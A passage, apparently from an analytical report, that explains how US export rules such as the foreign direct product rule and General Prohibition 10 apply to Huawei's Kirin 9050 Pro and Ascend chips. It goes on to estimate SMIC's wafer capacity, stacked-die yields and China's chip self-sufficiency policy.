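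American chips made up 5.2% of the value of the parts in Huawei's Mate 40E, too little to bring the whole phone under US jurisdiction even if all of the chips had been controlled. Their suppliers still needed a licence to sell them to Huawei.

For some chipmaking machines bound for China, however, the limit is zero, so a single US-origin chip inside one can bring it under the regulations unless an exemption applies.

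#### American technology, software and equipment

The foreign direct product rule can cover goods that contain nothing American. The rule can apply to a chip that is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as a chip design program. It can also apply if the chip comes from a factory whose equipment is the direct product of such technology.

A single machine is enough for a chip to count under the US rules if it is a "major component" of the factory, which the regulations define as equipment "essential to the 'production' of an item", including testing equipment. The machine qualifies "whether made in the U.S. or a foreign country", as long as it is the direct product of US-origin technology or software in one of 24 listed categories. An etching machine that Lam Research assembles in Malaysia from American designs can therefore count.

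The rule has several versions, most of them for particular products or destinations. The Huawei version is unusual because it covers ordinary chips but depends on who the customer is. The current test, from BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), is whether the supplier knows that the item will go into, or help to make, something "produced, purchased, or ordered by" Huawei or a listed affiliate, or that one of them is a party to the transaction.

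Later versions of the rule cover chipmaking machines. BIS (2024) introduced one in December 2024 for machines going to certain listed Chinese factories. Under the current text, a foreign machine can be covered merely because it contains a chip made in a factory that uses American-derived equipment, as nearly all chips are. Many machines from allied countries are exempt.

### A worked example

Suppose that a Chinese foundry makes a 5G phone processor for Huawei, and that:

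- no part of the chip or its package is American;
- Huawei's engineers used no American software or technology;
- the production line includes one American etching machine, which the foundry bought legally in 2019 and which derives from technology in the listed categories;
- the foundry knows that the chip is for Huawei and has no licence from BIS.

The chip is not in the United States and does not originate there. Its American content is 0%, so the de minimis rule does not apply. The engineers used no American software or technology, so the chip is not a direct product of either.

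A factory cannot make a modern processor without etching, so the etching machine is very likely a "major component". Because the foundry also knows that Huawei is the buyer, the chip is subject to US export rules despite having no American parts.

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* forbids anyone to "reexport, export from abroad, or transfer (in-country)" such a chip without a licence or an exception. A transfer is any change of end user or end use within one country, so the foundry needs permission even to deliver the chip within Shenzhen. The rule covers wafers at every stage, so the foundry also needs permission to hand an unfinished wafer to another company for bonding. BIS presumes it will deny licences for Huawei but considers items for 4G and older networks case by case. Qualcomm's licence for 4G phone chips fits that policy, but a 5G processor would not qualify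 for case-by-case review.

The Huawei rule would not apply if the foundry sold the same chip to Xiaomi and Huawei was not involved. If the foundry replaced every American-derived machine, its factory would no longer be a reason for the rule to cover the chip. The word "essential" is also open to argument if the foundry has a Chinese machine that could do the same step.

Even a Kirin made in an all-Chinese factory could fall under US export control if Huawei designed it with Cadence's software, because the chip could then qualify as a direct product of that software. The regulations also treat a key that renews a software licence like the software itself, so if Huawei's old copies needed new keys after May 2019, the supplier could not legally issue them without an export licence. Technology published in a patent is outside the regulations, so Huawei's use of Qualcomm's patents does not put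 the Kirin under US export control.

Chinese customs practice and US export law give quite different results for the same chips:

| Chip | Origin by Chinese customs practice | Under US export rules if Huawei is the buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 (Mate 50 Pro) | Taiwan | Yes, and Qualcomm had a licence |
| Kirin 9000 | Taiwan | Yes, since 2020 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | China | Very likely, because of SMIC's machines |
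| NXP chip made in Texas | United States | Yes, as a US-origin item |
| Chip made without any American-derived machines, software or technology | China | No |

Nikkei Asia's phrase "free of US supply restrictions" therefore probably misstates the Kirin 9050 Pro's legal position, even if the chip has no American component.

### The 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

BIS has publicly applied similar reasoning to Huawei's AI chips. In May 2025, its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* warned companies about the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS thought Chinese companies had probably designed such chips with American software or made them on American-derived equipment. It saw a "high probability" that they had needed a licence, for example to send the design files to the foundry or to deliver the finished chips. If nobody had obtained it, production had probably broken US law.

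General Prohibition 10 also applies to people who had no part in production. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, transport, service or use an item subject to the regulations if they know of a violation connected with it. *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, by the law firm Freshfields, compares the guidance to an industry-wide "is informed" letter, a notice that BIS normally sends to individual companies. After such a warning, a company that uses Ascend chips would find it hard to claim that it did not know of a violation. BIS exempted people who obtain a chip solely to analyse it, even if the analysis destroys it.

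The presumption doesn't cover Kirin chips because it applies to processors above certain performance thresholds, a category called 3A090. The main measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Huawei compared its old and new phone NPUs at 29 trillion operations per second, which at eight bits gives a score of 232. The category starts at 1,600, so a chip with several times that performance would still fall below it.

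The legal reasoning in the BIS guidance on AI chips also extends to phone chips. The guidance relies partly on the Huawei version of the direct product rule, which is not limited to AI chips, and General Prohibition 10 covers any item subject to the regulations. If SMIC made the Kirin 9050 Pro on American machines without a licence, a company that knew this and traded in the chip could in principle be breaking US law. An ordinary phone buyer has little reason to worry, because BIS would have to prove the buyer knew and has published no comparable warning about Kirin chips.

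US officials had already considered this possibility for an earlier Kirin chip, the Mate 60 Pro's processor. The government opened an investigation into it in September 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government still investigating alleged chip sanctions breach by SMIC*. In March 2024 a congressman asked Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, whether SMIC had broken export rules. Estevez answered, "Potentially, yes," according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC Potentially Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024). No public finding or penalty against SMIC over that chip seems to have followed.

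### The rules in late 2026

The Huawei rule was still in the regulations in August 2026, and no later change seems to have removed it. The most recent measures concern other matters. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese AI companies using American AI chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That rule does not affect phone processors made in China.

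BIS also extended the suspension of its Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). That rule would apply Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The suspension does not help Huawei or HiSilicon, which are listed by name, but it may help unlisted suppliers in which they or SMIC hold a large stake. At the same time, China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures, including additional tariffs on American goods (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

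### Why production in China continues

SMIC must obtain the licence for a Kirin delivery, but the United States has limited power over the company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because it could not risk losing its American customers and equipment suppliers. But SMIC sells mainly to Chinese customers and is already on the Entity List. Washington could still refuse more of the licences that SMIC's American suppliers request, but it can't stop deliveries between two Chinese factories.

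BIS would also struggle to collect evidence in China. Its officials must respect the host country's laws as far as possible when working abroad, and they need Chinese cooperation to inspect a factory there. Moving an American machine from an older production line to one for Kirin chips may require a licence because it changes the machine's end use, but BIS might never learn of the move. A company that blocks an inspection risks being put on the Entity List, but that risk does little to deter companies already on it.

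After the Ascend guidance, China's commerce ministry said that those who carried out the American measures "must bear corresponding legal responsibilities", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). By then, BIS had deleted from its press release a statement that using the chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US rules, though it kept the guidance. US regulations do not exempt companies for obeying foreign law, so a multinational may face conflicting demands. For SMIC, the Chinese government's wishes matter more.

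Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also blamed BIS, accusing it in November 2024 of an "overall aversion to enforcing export controls" against Huawei and SMIC (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, 2024). He was criticising a Democratic administration, but the lack of any announced result from the Mate 60 Pro investigation lends the complaint some support.

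Outside China the rules have been much more effective, although they depend on what a foundry knows about its customer. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* recounts that chips TSMC made for a Chinese company, Sophgo, turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B. The US government responded in early 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to check their end customers, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Huawei would find it harder to hide an order for a Kirin, because laboratories open its flagship phones within weeks and can recognise a TSMC process. For its phone processors, Huawei is therefore largely limited to Chinese foundries, which have little advanced capacity.

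## Output, sales and China's self-sufficiency policy

On 29 September, two days before the Mate 90 launch, Yu told international reporters that Huawei had largely freed itself from dependence on American technology. He was speaking about phone chips, HarmonyOS and Chinese suppliers. This appears to be the broadest claim on the subject that a Huawei executive has made on record since the launch of the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), which reports the claim, lists Huawei's own summary of the session among its sources and criticises many reports for leaving out what Yu said next. He went on to concede that Chinese factories still rely on DUV lithography and can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand.

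### Phones and AI chips share the same factories

Pan and Baptista report that Yu said Huawei's Ascend AI processors "also draw on that same capacity". When a reporter asked how Huawei divides the supply, Yu said that the company's production plan includes phones and that capacity, though tight, roughly covers current phone shipments. This is only limited reassurance, because he also said that higher phone prices had held shipments down.

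Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman (the Xu Zhijun who spoke about design software in 2023), said that the supply of Ascend AI chips falls far short of Chinese demand and that Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad. He urged suppliers to increase production quickly. The Ascend 950PR, mainly for running finished AI models, was on sale only in small numbers. Xu expected large deliveries of systems with the 950DT, mainly for training models, to begin around the end of the year. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the older 910C had already sold out by August.

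Some of the Ascend shortage comes from scarce high-bandwidth memory rather than from SMIC. AI processors need this memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory chips next to the processor. Its cost helped push the indicated price of a 950DT card above 250,000 yuan, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price rise is therefore poor evidence of a wafer shortage. Yu's remark about phone chips is better evidence, because phones don't use this kind of memory.

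Huawei also has to compete with SMIC's other customers for 7nm capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called that capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. One rival, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by rebalancing its commitments to other important customers, including Huawei.

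### How many wafers can China make?

Nobody outside the industry knows how many wafers China produces at 7 nm and below, and the two best-known estimates are far apart. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for these chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources in February 2026 put the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month.

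Part of the gap may come from the difference between capacity, which is what a factory could process with all its machines running well, and output, which is what it actually processes. But that difference would hardly explain a factor of more than two when customers were queuing. SemiAnalysis also forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025, yet Xu and Yu were still complaining about capacity nine months later. This is a reason to lean towards the lower estimate, but not to adopt it outright, because demand may have grown faster than SemiAnalysis expected.

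SMIC's published figures are of little use for estimating output of the Kirin 9050 Pro. The company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and Hua Hong used 102.8%, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). (A factory can exceed 100% by processing more wafers than its nominal capacity.) Both figures cover all the companies' production lines, most of which make much simpler chips. Smartphone chips brought in 17% of SMIC's revenue that quarter, or a little over $500 million, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026), but SMIC does not disclose how much of that came from processors.

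Hua Hong should eventually ease the shortage with the N+2 and N+3 processes that SMIC is licensing to it. STEEL Team and colleagues name Hua Hong's affiliate Huali (HLMC) as a recipient and say SMIC is not licensing the processes by choice. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Hua Hong's listed company has since completed the share issue for its purchase of 97.5% of Huali Microelectronics, according to Chen (2026) in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. It is unclear whether the purchase includes the factory that will run the licensed processes.

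A second manufacturer would make it harder for Washington to stop Kirin production by acting against SMIC alone. But the licence does little to reduce dependence on foreign toolmakers, because it provides only knowledge and Hua Hong needs the same kinds of lithography, etching and inspection equipment as SMIC.

### What stacking costs in wafers

LogicFolding makes the shortage worse, because each Kirin 9050 Pro needs two dies. Engineers estimate how many dies fit on a round wafer with the formula

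dies per wafer = πd² / (4S) − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second subtracts the incomplete rectangles around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and the new chip's 120.65 mm² dies, this gives 586 − 61 = 525. The Kirin 9030 Pro's die of roughly 140 mm² gives 505 − 56 = 449.

Two wafers bonded together therefore yield at most 525 new chips, while two wafers of the old design yielded 898, so Huawei needs about 70% more wafers per chip. But if the lower die is made on N+2, the new chip needs only one N+3 die, which is smaller than the old one, and Huawei needs about 15% fewer N+3 wafers per chip. That would be a sensible way to save capacity on SMIC's best process, provided N+2 wafers aren't equally scarce.

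All this assumes perfect wafers. In reality specks of dust and printing errors ruin some dies, and large dies suffer more because each offers a bigger target. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of dies that work) is

yield = e^(−D × S)

where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. SMIC does not publish D. With an assumed 0.2 defects per cm², about 76% of Kirin 9030 Pro dies would work, and about 79% of the new, smaller dies. But a stacked chip works only if both its dies do, so the yields multiply: 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62, even if the bonding itself never fails.

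| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 449 | 525 |
| Wafers per 1,000 chips, no defects | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| N+3 wafers among them | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Wafers per 1,000 working chips, 0.2 defects per cm² | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| N+3 wafers among them | 2.9 | 3.1 |

With these defects, the new chip needs about twice as many wafers as the old one, and the saving on N+3 becomes a small increase. The break-even point is about 0.16 defects per cm², which would give the Kirin 9030 Pro a yield of 80%.

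The multiplication reduces output so much because Huawei's partners bond whole wafers and can't choose which dies are paired, so a good die often ends up on a bad one. A factory that cut up the wafers first, tested the dies and joined only good ones would get about 413 working chips from the same two wafers instead of 324. The strict export controls on machines that place single dies therefore probably reduce Huawei's output.

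The model may overstate the new chip's losses from defects. The lower die is apparently mostly cache, and designers usually give a cache spare rows that can replace faulty ones. N+2 is older than N+3, and factories tend to reduce defects with practice. Huawei could also sell chips with one faulty core as a lower-end version.

Huawei has not published a yield for the Kirin 9050 Pro. For Ascend chips, 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* considers a scenario that assumes a yield below 50%. A yield of 50% would be less alarming for phones than it sounds, because the Ascend dies are so large. The research group Epoch AI puts each of the Ascend 910C's two main dies at about 665 mm². At that size, a 50% yield corresponds to only 0.1 defects per cm², and 78% of stacked Kirin chips would work at that defect density. A 30% yield would correspond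 to 0.18 defects per cm², which is beyond the break-even point.

Huawei seems to have responded to the same problem in its AI chips. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and says yield is the likely reason they are smaller. By the formula, a wafer holds about 143 of these dies, enough for about 72 processors. The same wafer could make about 263 Kirins, so each Ascend 950 takes the place of three or four phone chips.

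Product prices give a rough idea of the sales Huawei gives up by continuing to make phones. Huxiu reports a price of more than 80,000 yuan for a 950PR card, and the cheapest phone with the new Kirin for which this report has a price costs 9,999 yuan. If each card carries one processor, a wafer of AI processors could bring in more than twice the sales of a wafer of Kirins, before accounting for defects. At 0.2 defects per cm², it would still bring in about 1.6 times as much. Large dies are more likely to be defective, but Huawei can discard the bad ones before assembly. Sales aren't profit, and both products contain a lot of expensive memory. Still, Huawei evidently values its phone business enough to reserve wafers for it while customers are asking for more AI processors.

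### Which phones get the chip, and how they sell

Huawei has kept the Kirin 9050 Pro for its most expensive phones. It is in the Mate XT 2 and the Mate 90 Pro Max, but not in the ordinary Mate 90 or the Mate 90 Pro, which start at 5,999 and 6,999 yuan. A wafer shortage would explain this well, but so would ordinary marketing, as phone makers often save their best processor for the top model. The Mate 90 Pro Max costs 9,999 yuan with 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage, which is 2,000 yuan more than the same version of the Mate 80 Pro Max cost at launch. The higher price does not prove that the chip is expensive to make, as Yu said that more expensive memory had added an average of $200 to the cost of each Huawei phone.

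Before the chip arrived, Huawei led the Chinese smartphone market in the second quarter of 2026. It had 22.6% of shipments and shipped 19.4% more phones than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by Xinhua. From January to August, IDC counted a 13% rise for Huawei while the market as a whole shrank by 7%, so Huawei's share grew by about a fifth.

The Kirin 9050 Pro did not contribute to these sales because it reached shops only in September. The sales may not reflect any progress in advanced chips. The average price of a Huawei phone fell by 14.7% to $628 in the second quarter, while the average for all brands in China rose by 11.3%. Huawei apparently grew by selling more of its cheaper phones, which need less silicon from SMIC's best process. The new chip debuted in folding phones, and Yu put Huawei's share of that market in China at about 75%.

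A larger figure that circulated in October, 100 million Kirin devices since 2023, comes from Xu Songyu's briefing on 13 October. The earliest account appears to be Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, which uses the word "products". This does not mean 100 million phones, because Huawei also puts Kirin chips in other devices, such as laptops. Many of the devices will also have had smaller and cheaper chips than the flagships.

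Even so, the number gives a sense of scale. Spread over the roughly three years since the Mate 60 Pro, it comes to about 2.7 million chips a month. If all of them were as large as the Kirin 9030 Pro, and SMIC's wafers had 0.2 defects per cm², they would take about 8,000 wafers a month, which fits both capacity estimates. If Huawei switched all these products to stacked chips like the Kirin 9050 Pro, it would need more than 16,000 wafers a month. That would be just over a quarter of SMIC's advanced capacity by SemiAnalysis' estimate for 2026, but nearly all of China's by Nikkei's, leaving almost nothing for AI. Huawei has told reporters that it will use LogicFolding in more phones, so it must expect capacity to grow.

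### What the state wants and what it pays for

The Chinese government shares that expectation. Nikkei's sources described a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The second target looks very ambitious, since TSMC processes around 1.3 million wafers a month across old and new processes, according to heise online.

These goals fit China's current five-year plan (2026–2030). In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits, basic software and advanced materials.

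The best-known state vehicle for buying stakes in chip companies is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its third round, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. In June 2026 the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). With a state fund as a major shareholder, SMIC can build capacity that a purely commercial foundry might consider too expensive. The fund's stake also helps explain why SMIC would hand its best processes to a competitor.

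Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China also required chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. The government has not published the rule, and officials reportedly relax it for advanced lines where Chinese machines aren't available. A factory could therefore meet the quota and still buy up to half its machines abroad, and the lines that make Huawei's best chips, such as the Kirin, are the most likely to get an exemption. The exemption suggests that the government doubts SMIC can already make 7 nm chips without foreign machines.

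Beijing also steers demand. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Since January 2026, products made in China have had a 20% price advantage in government tenders. The tender rule defines a domestic product by where it is made and, eventually, by how much of its cost arises in China. It has no separate test for American parts, so the government's standard differs from Huawei's claim that the Kirin contains no US-made components.

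China's measured self-sufficiency in chips has lagged behind its targets. An earlier programme, Made in China 2025, aimed to meet 70% of the country's demand for chips from domestic production by 2025. The market researcher IC Insights calculated that production in China met 16.7% of demand by value in 2021 and forecast 21.2% for 2026. The 2021 figure includes the Chinese factories of foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, and companies with headquarters in China met only 6.6% of demand. The rate has probably risen faster since then than IC Insights forecast, but it is unlikely to have reached 70%.

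A national average is also weak evidence about one product. Huawei can make a flagship processor in China while the country imports most of its memory and AI chips, or the reverse. Hsiao (2026) writes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that the foundries showed in early 2026 that they could fill their factories, raise prices and make money with older processes. They did not show that China had caught up in lithography, high-end measurement or the most advanced chips.

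### Have the export controls backfired?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the most prominent critic of the controls. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants", according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Nvidia warned investors in August that its absence from Chinese data centres was helping rivals win customers and developers. Huawei's Eric Xu believes Ascend has already overtaken Nvidia in China, though he gave no market shares and relied on the company's own data.

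SMIC has also profited. Its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says American sanctions have given it a captive market for AI chips. *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (Evertiq, 2026) puts SMIC's share of global foundry revenue at 5.4%, just behind Samsung's 5.9%. In the third quarter, SMIC's net profit more than doubled from a year earlier. Industry observers quoted by Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, consider the switch to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

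Huang wants to sell chips in China, and the Global Times, Ma's newspaper, belongs to the Communist Party, so neither is neutral. SMIC's results are also weaker evidence than they look, because its managers attributed the third-quarter growth partly to power, memory and controller chips that support AI processors, which generally don't need a 7 nm process. Chinese policy also helped Chinese chipmakers. By the time Huang had persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia AI chip, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

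The argument is stronger for Huawei's phone chips. Until 2020 Huawei designed its processors for TSMC, and while it could order 5 nm chips there, it had no commercial reason to help SMIC develop a 7 nm process. The American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC and gave SMIC a demanding customer with a large budget. The same rules probably led Huawei to develop LogicFolding, or at least to develop it sooner, as the company's release suggests.

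Defenders of the controls can reply that the chips Huawei got this way are worse and scarcer than those it lost. STEEL Team and colleagues largely agree in the case of SMIC. They find that the ban on EUV machines made advanced chips costlier and more complex but did not stop progress, and they expect each further step to be harder than the last. They judge that China is still advancing but is not closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. The Kirin 9050 Pro fits that description. It clearly improves on its predecessor, but it remains well behind Apple's chips in single-core speed and uses up far more wafers.

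Critics of the export controls point to where Chinese customers now spend their money, while defenders point to how much computing power those customers get for it. The controls could have both shifted demand to Chinese suppliers and limited what those suppliers deliver, which would produce full order books alongside a shortage. The remaining disagreement is about how long the supply limit will last. If China reaches 100,000 advanced wafers a month by 2028, Huawei could put stacked chips in all its Kirin products using only about a sixth of that output, and volume would be much less of a constraint. Reaching that output depends above all on lithography machines, which SMIC and Hua Hong still have to buy from ASML or keep running without its help.
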